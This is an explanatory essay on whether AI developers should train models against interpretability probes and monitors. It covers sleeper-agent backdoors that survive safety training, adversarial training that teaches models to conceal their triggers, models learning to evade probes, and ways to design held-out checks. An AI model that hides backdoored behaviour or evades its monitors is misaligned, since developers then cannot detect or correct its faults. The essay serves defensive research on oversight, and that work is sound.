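The most worrying evidence about training on inputs comes from language models. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted trojans in language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

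Concealment occurred here even though the training examples had sensible labels. The adversarial training used automatically generated inputs that made the model misbehave, and penalized the misbehaviour. This can correct the model on the inputs that testers find while leaving the real trigger intact.

Later work makes the finding look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication in which how well the trojans persisted depended on details such as which model contained them. Some effects were reversed. For example, training on distilled step-by-step reasoning seemed to make a trojan easier to remove, whereas Hubinger's group had found that it made one harder to remove. The original result shows that concealment can happen, but the replication gives little basis for predicting when it will.

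Other researchers have tried to get around the problem with methods such as latent adversarial training, which does not require knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) observes that trojaned models tend to memorize the data used to plant the trojan, and tries to extract examples of that data from the model. Such a method could serve as a check on adversarial training, since testers would not need to provoke the behaviour first.

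### Training on probe scores

A probe's score can influence training directly or indirectly. If a penalty λp(h) is part of the loss, where h stands for the model's activations and p is the probe's reading, then its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

λ · ∂p/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

This tells the training program exactly how to change the activations to lower the reading. Reinforcement learning uses the score differently. The model writes a response, receives a reward R minus the penalty, and becomes more or less likely to write such responses again:

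E [ (R − λp) · ∂ log π/∂θ ]

Here π is the probability of the response. The probe's reading is a number that weights the whole response, so no gradient passes through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, considers the lack of a gradient through the probe important but warns that indirect pressure can still have harmful effects. Single-step adversarial training supports the warning. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes through the attack, but training still produces weights that make it ineffective.

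Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both direct and indirect pressure on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. They trained probes to recognize toxic replies from one layer's activations. In the indirect version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and preference training taught it to favour the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. For comparison, they repeated this using an ordinary text classifier instead of the probes to choose the replies.

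The table shows the share of toxic replies to 100 new comments, which was 23% before training, and how well probes could still detect toxicity afterwards, measured by area under the ROC curve. Held-out probes are older probes that were not used in training, and retrained probes were trained on the finished model's activations.

| Who chose the replies | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
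|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes together | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes that had chosen the replies also still worked, with scores of 0.977 and 0.987. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish good replies from bad ones. This would not explain why the probes got worse when a text classifier chose the replies. Perhaps the toxic replies that remained in that case were milder and harder to detect. Each result comes from one training run, and with 100 test comments the standard error on an 11% toxicity rate is about three percentage points, so the differences between the three methods may be due to chance.

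In the direct version, the model learned to imitate a set of toxic comments while a penalty on the probe's reading discouraged toxicity. The penalty had little effect. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35% with it and to 38% without it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, scoring 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty. Retrained probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, so the model may have learned to evade particular probes slightly, but it still contained the information about toxicity.

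Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports a larger experiment on false statements, or hallucinations, in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Probes flag claims that are probably false, the model corrects or withdraws them, and other probes score the corrections. Those scores are the reward for reinforcement learning. Goodfire develops interpretability tools and has since announced a platform for training language models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

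The probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads text written by the model being trained. The model being trained can change its score only by changing what it writes, because the probes don't measure its own activations. It could still learn to write inaccurate text that scores well.

With the whole system running, hallucinations on 999 test prompts fell by 58%. Only about 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false statements by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which kept later sentences from building on earlier mistakes, and the rest came from the corrected statements themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by about 31%, so much of the 58% reduction depends on the probes running alongside the model.

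The probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. Goodfire concludes that changing the behaviour was easier for the model than changing its internal representations. This is encouraging, but the model's own behaviour changed only modestly, and telling the truth or admitting ignorance was presumably an easy way to earn the reward. The result may not hold for tasks where honest answers score worse.

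Researchers have also found that models can learn to hide misbehaviour from the monitors used in their training, as *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes.

Probes can stop working even when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a case in which deception probes built on other tasks averaged an area under the curve of 0.376, worse than chance, across four models after ordinary reinforcement learning. So a drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to evade it. Retraining the probe doesn't always show whether the model has, either. In one test, an old probe and a refitted one both classified ordinary held-out examples perfectly, but on the same set of harder cases one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

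### A score that is tied to the behaviour

Some scores are harder to satisfy without changing the behaviour. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained image classifiers to keep their attribution maps stable under small changes to the image. An attribution map divides a class score among the parts of an image, and in the simplest case the parts add up to the score. Let I(x, c) be the map for class c and f_c(x) the score. If an attack changes x, which the network assigns to class y, into x′, which it assigns to class z, then

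½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, z) − I(x′, z)‖₁ ) ≥ ½ ( f_y(x) − f_z(x) )

Suppose a photograph scores 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". An attack must close this gap of 6 to change the answer to "fish". Each class's map adds up to that class's score, so the two maps together must change by at least 6, or an average of 3 per map. If small changes to the photograph can't move the maps that far, they can't change the answer to "fish".

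Both maps are necessary. Earlier researchers measured only one and found that an attack could leave it almost unchanged. In experiments by Boopathy's group, classifiers trained for stable maps, with no adversarial loss, were more robust to large perturbations than adversarially trained ones. But the training still relies on a search for the perturbations that disturb the maps most, so gradient masking remains possible. Nobody has shown a comparable guarantee for a hidden unit's activation or a toxicity probe's reading.

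### Should interpretability stay out of training?

If training on a tool's outputs both repairs models and weakens the tool, the result can be worse than no training. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw, and a tool catches 80% of flawed models and never flags a sound one. It catches eight, so two of the 92 models that pass, or 2.2%, are flawed.

Now suppose the developer first trains all the models using the tool. This repairs half of the flawed models, leaving five, but the tool now catches only one of those five (20%). The other four pass, twice as many as before, and make up 4.0% of the 99 models that pass. The training would reduce the share of flawed models among those that pass only if the tool still caught at least 58% of the remaining flawed models.

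If a second tool also caught 80% of flawed models, made its mistakes independently of the first and was unaffected by the training, it would leave an average of 0.8 flawed models among the roughly 96 that pass, or 0.8%. Using both tools only to check models, not to train them, would be safer, leaving an average of 0.4 among about 90, but the developer would have to discard nearly ten models instead of about four.

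Critics of training on interpretability tools' outputs worry that the tools could stop detecting misbehavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique", because developers need these tools to learn when a model is misbehaving.

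MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that using a test to choose among finished models is much safer than training models to pass it. In his example, 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards failures and tries new methods until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and the test is easy to circumvent, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%.

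The advantage depends on having some methods that work. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass, selecting a model that passed would raise the chance of getting an aligned one to about 2%. One reader also objected that different methods will probably succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. On this view, a developer has to decide which measures to train on and which to hold back.

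Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, similarly defends studying the technique. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes him as saying that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that he sees "no fundamental reason" to accept this for outputs and forbid it for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as behaving well for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching. Nanda claims that the matter depends on facts nobody yet knows, which supports running experiments but not immediate use in the largest models.

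Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends a version of this training based on the human brain. He agrees with critics that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. People feel rewarded or distressed by what they believe about a friend's situation, even when the friend is far away, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into rewards. Byrnes argues that those rewards update a person's desires, while separate learning from experience updates the beliefs, so the rewards put no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that the rewards could still reinforce an evasive plan that arose by chance.

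Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar purpose, since training cannot change the activations that the probes read. The similarity is only partial, because the trained model's beliefs and desires, if it has any, are not in separate parts that learn in different ways.

Critics and defenders both want some reliable check to survive training. They disagree about whether training on one tool's outputs leaves other tools reliable, and experiments so far cover only a few tools and behaviours.

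In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools would have to run constantly, so they would be ones that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. Slower, more thorough tools, such as automated agents that investigate a model, would test the result. Goodfire calls this approach hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before being used near the training of a leading model. It also concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent two of them can be.

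### Designing a held-out check

A developer has to set up the check before training starts, because afterwards it may be impossible to find a tool or a set of failures that the training has not touched. For an image classifier trained on synthesized patches, the division might look like this:

| Stage | Method | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Patches from an image generator | Label them and train on them |
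| During training | Longer searches from random starting points, on pairs of classes kept out of training | Stop, or return to earlier weights |
| After training | Natural photographs, and people trying to fool the model | Accept or reject the model |

The middle stage needs its own methods because its results influence the final model. Pan's program, for example, used one attack to decide when to reset the weights, and Pan tested the finished network with a separate set of attacks. At least one of the final methods should avoid the trained model's gradients, since masking could defeat every gradient search at once. Options include natural photographs, evolutionary searches, and inputs synthesized on frozen copies of other models. For a language model, the final stage could include probes that nobody used in training. The developer should run each probe both in its original form and refitted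 to the finished model, and investigate any case where the two versions disagree.

The developer also needs to know how many flaws the check misses, and can estimate this by planting flaws, as the trojan benchmark did. The developer could plant 20 trojans in copies of the model, put the copies through the same training, and use the true triggers to count how many trojans survive. The share of survivors that the check catches is its detection rate after training. If ten survive and the check catches eight, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20% but not a fall to 70%. Planted trojans are often easier to find than natural faults, so some should work only occasionally or be triggered by ordinary objects. For language models, Anthropic has released a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a known hidden objective, along with its training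 data, so that researchers can test auditing methods.

Two comparison models would make the results easier to interpret. One should be trained for as long as the repaired model, on the same number of ordinary examples, because probes can deteriorate under any kind of training. The other should be the original model, tested with the same search budget. If the search finds failures in both comparison models but not in the repaired one, the developer can test the repaired model on the old natural triggers, such as the traffic light. A wrong answer means the training concealed the flaw.

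Finally, the developer should decide in advance what result would lead to rejection, and record every version that takes the final test. Suppose five successive versions all have the same flaw, and the test has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the final test finds a failure, the developer can train on it, but the next version will then need a new final test.
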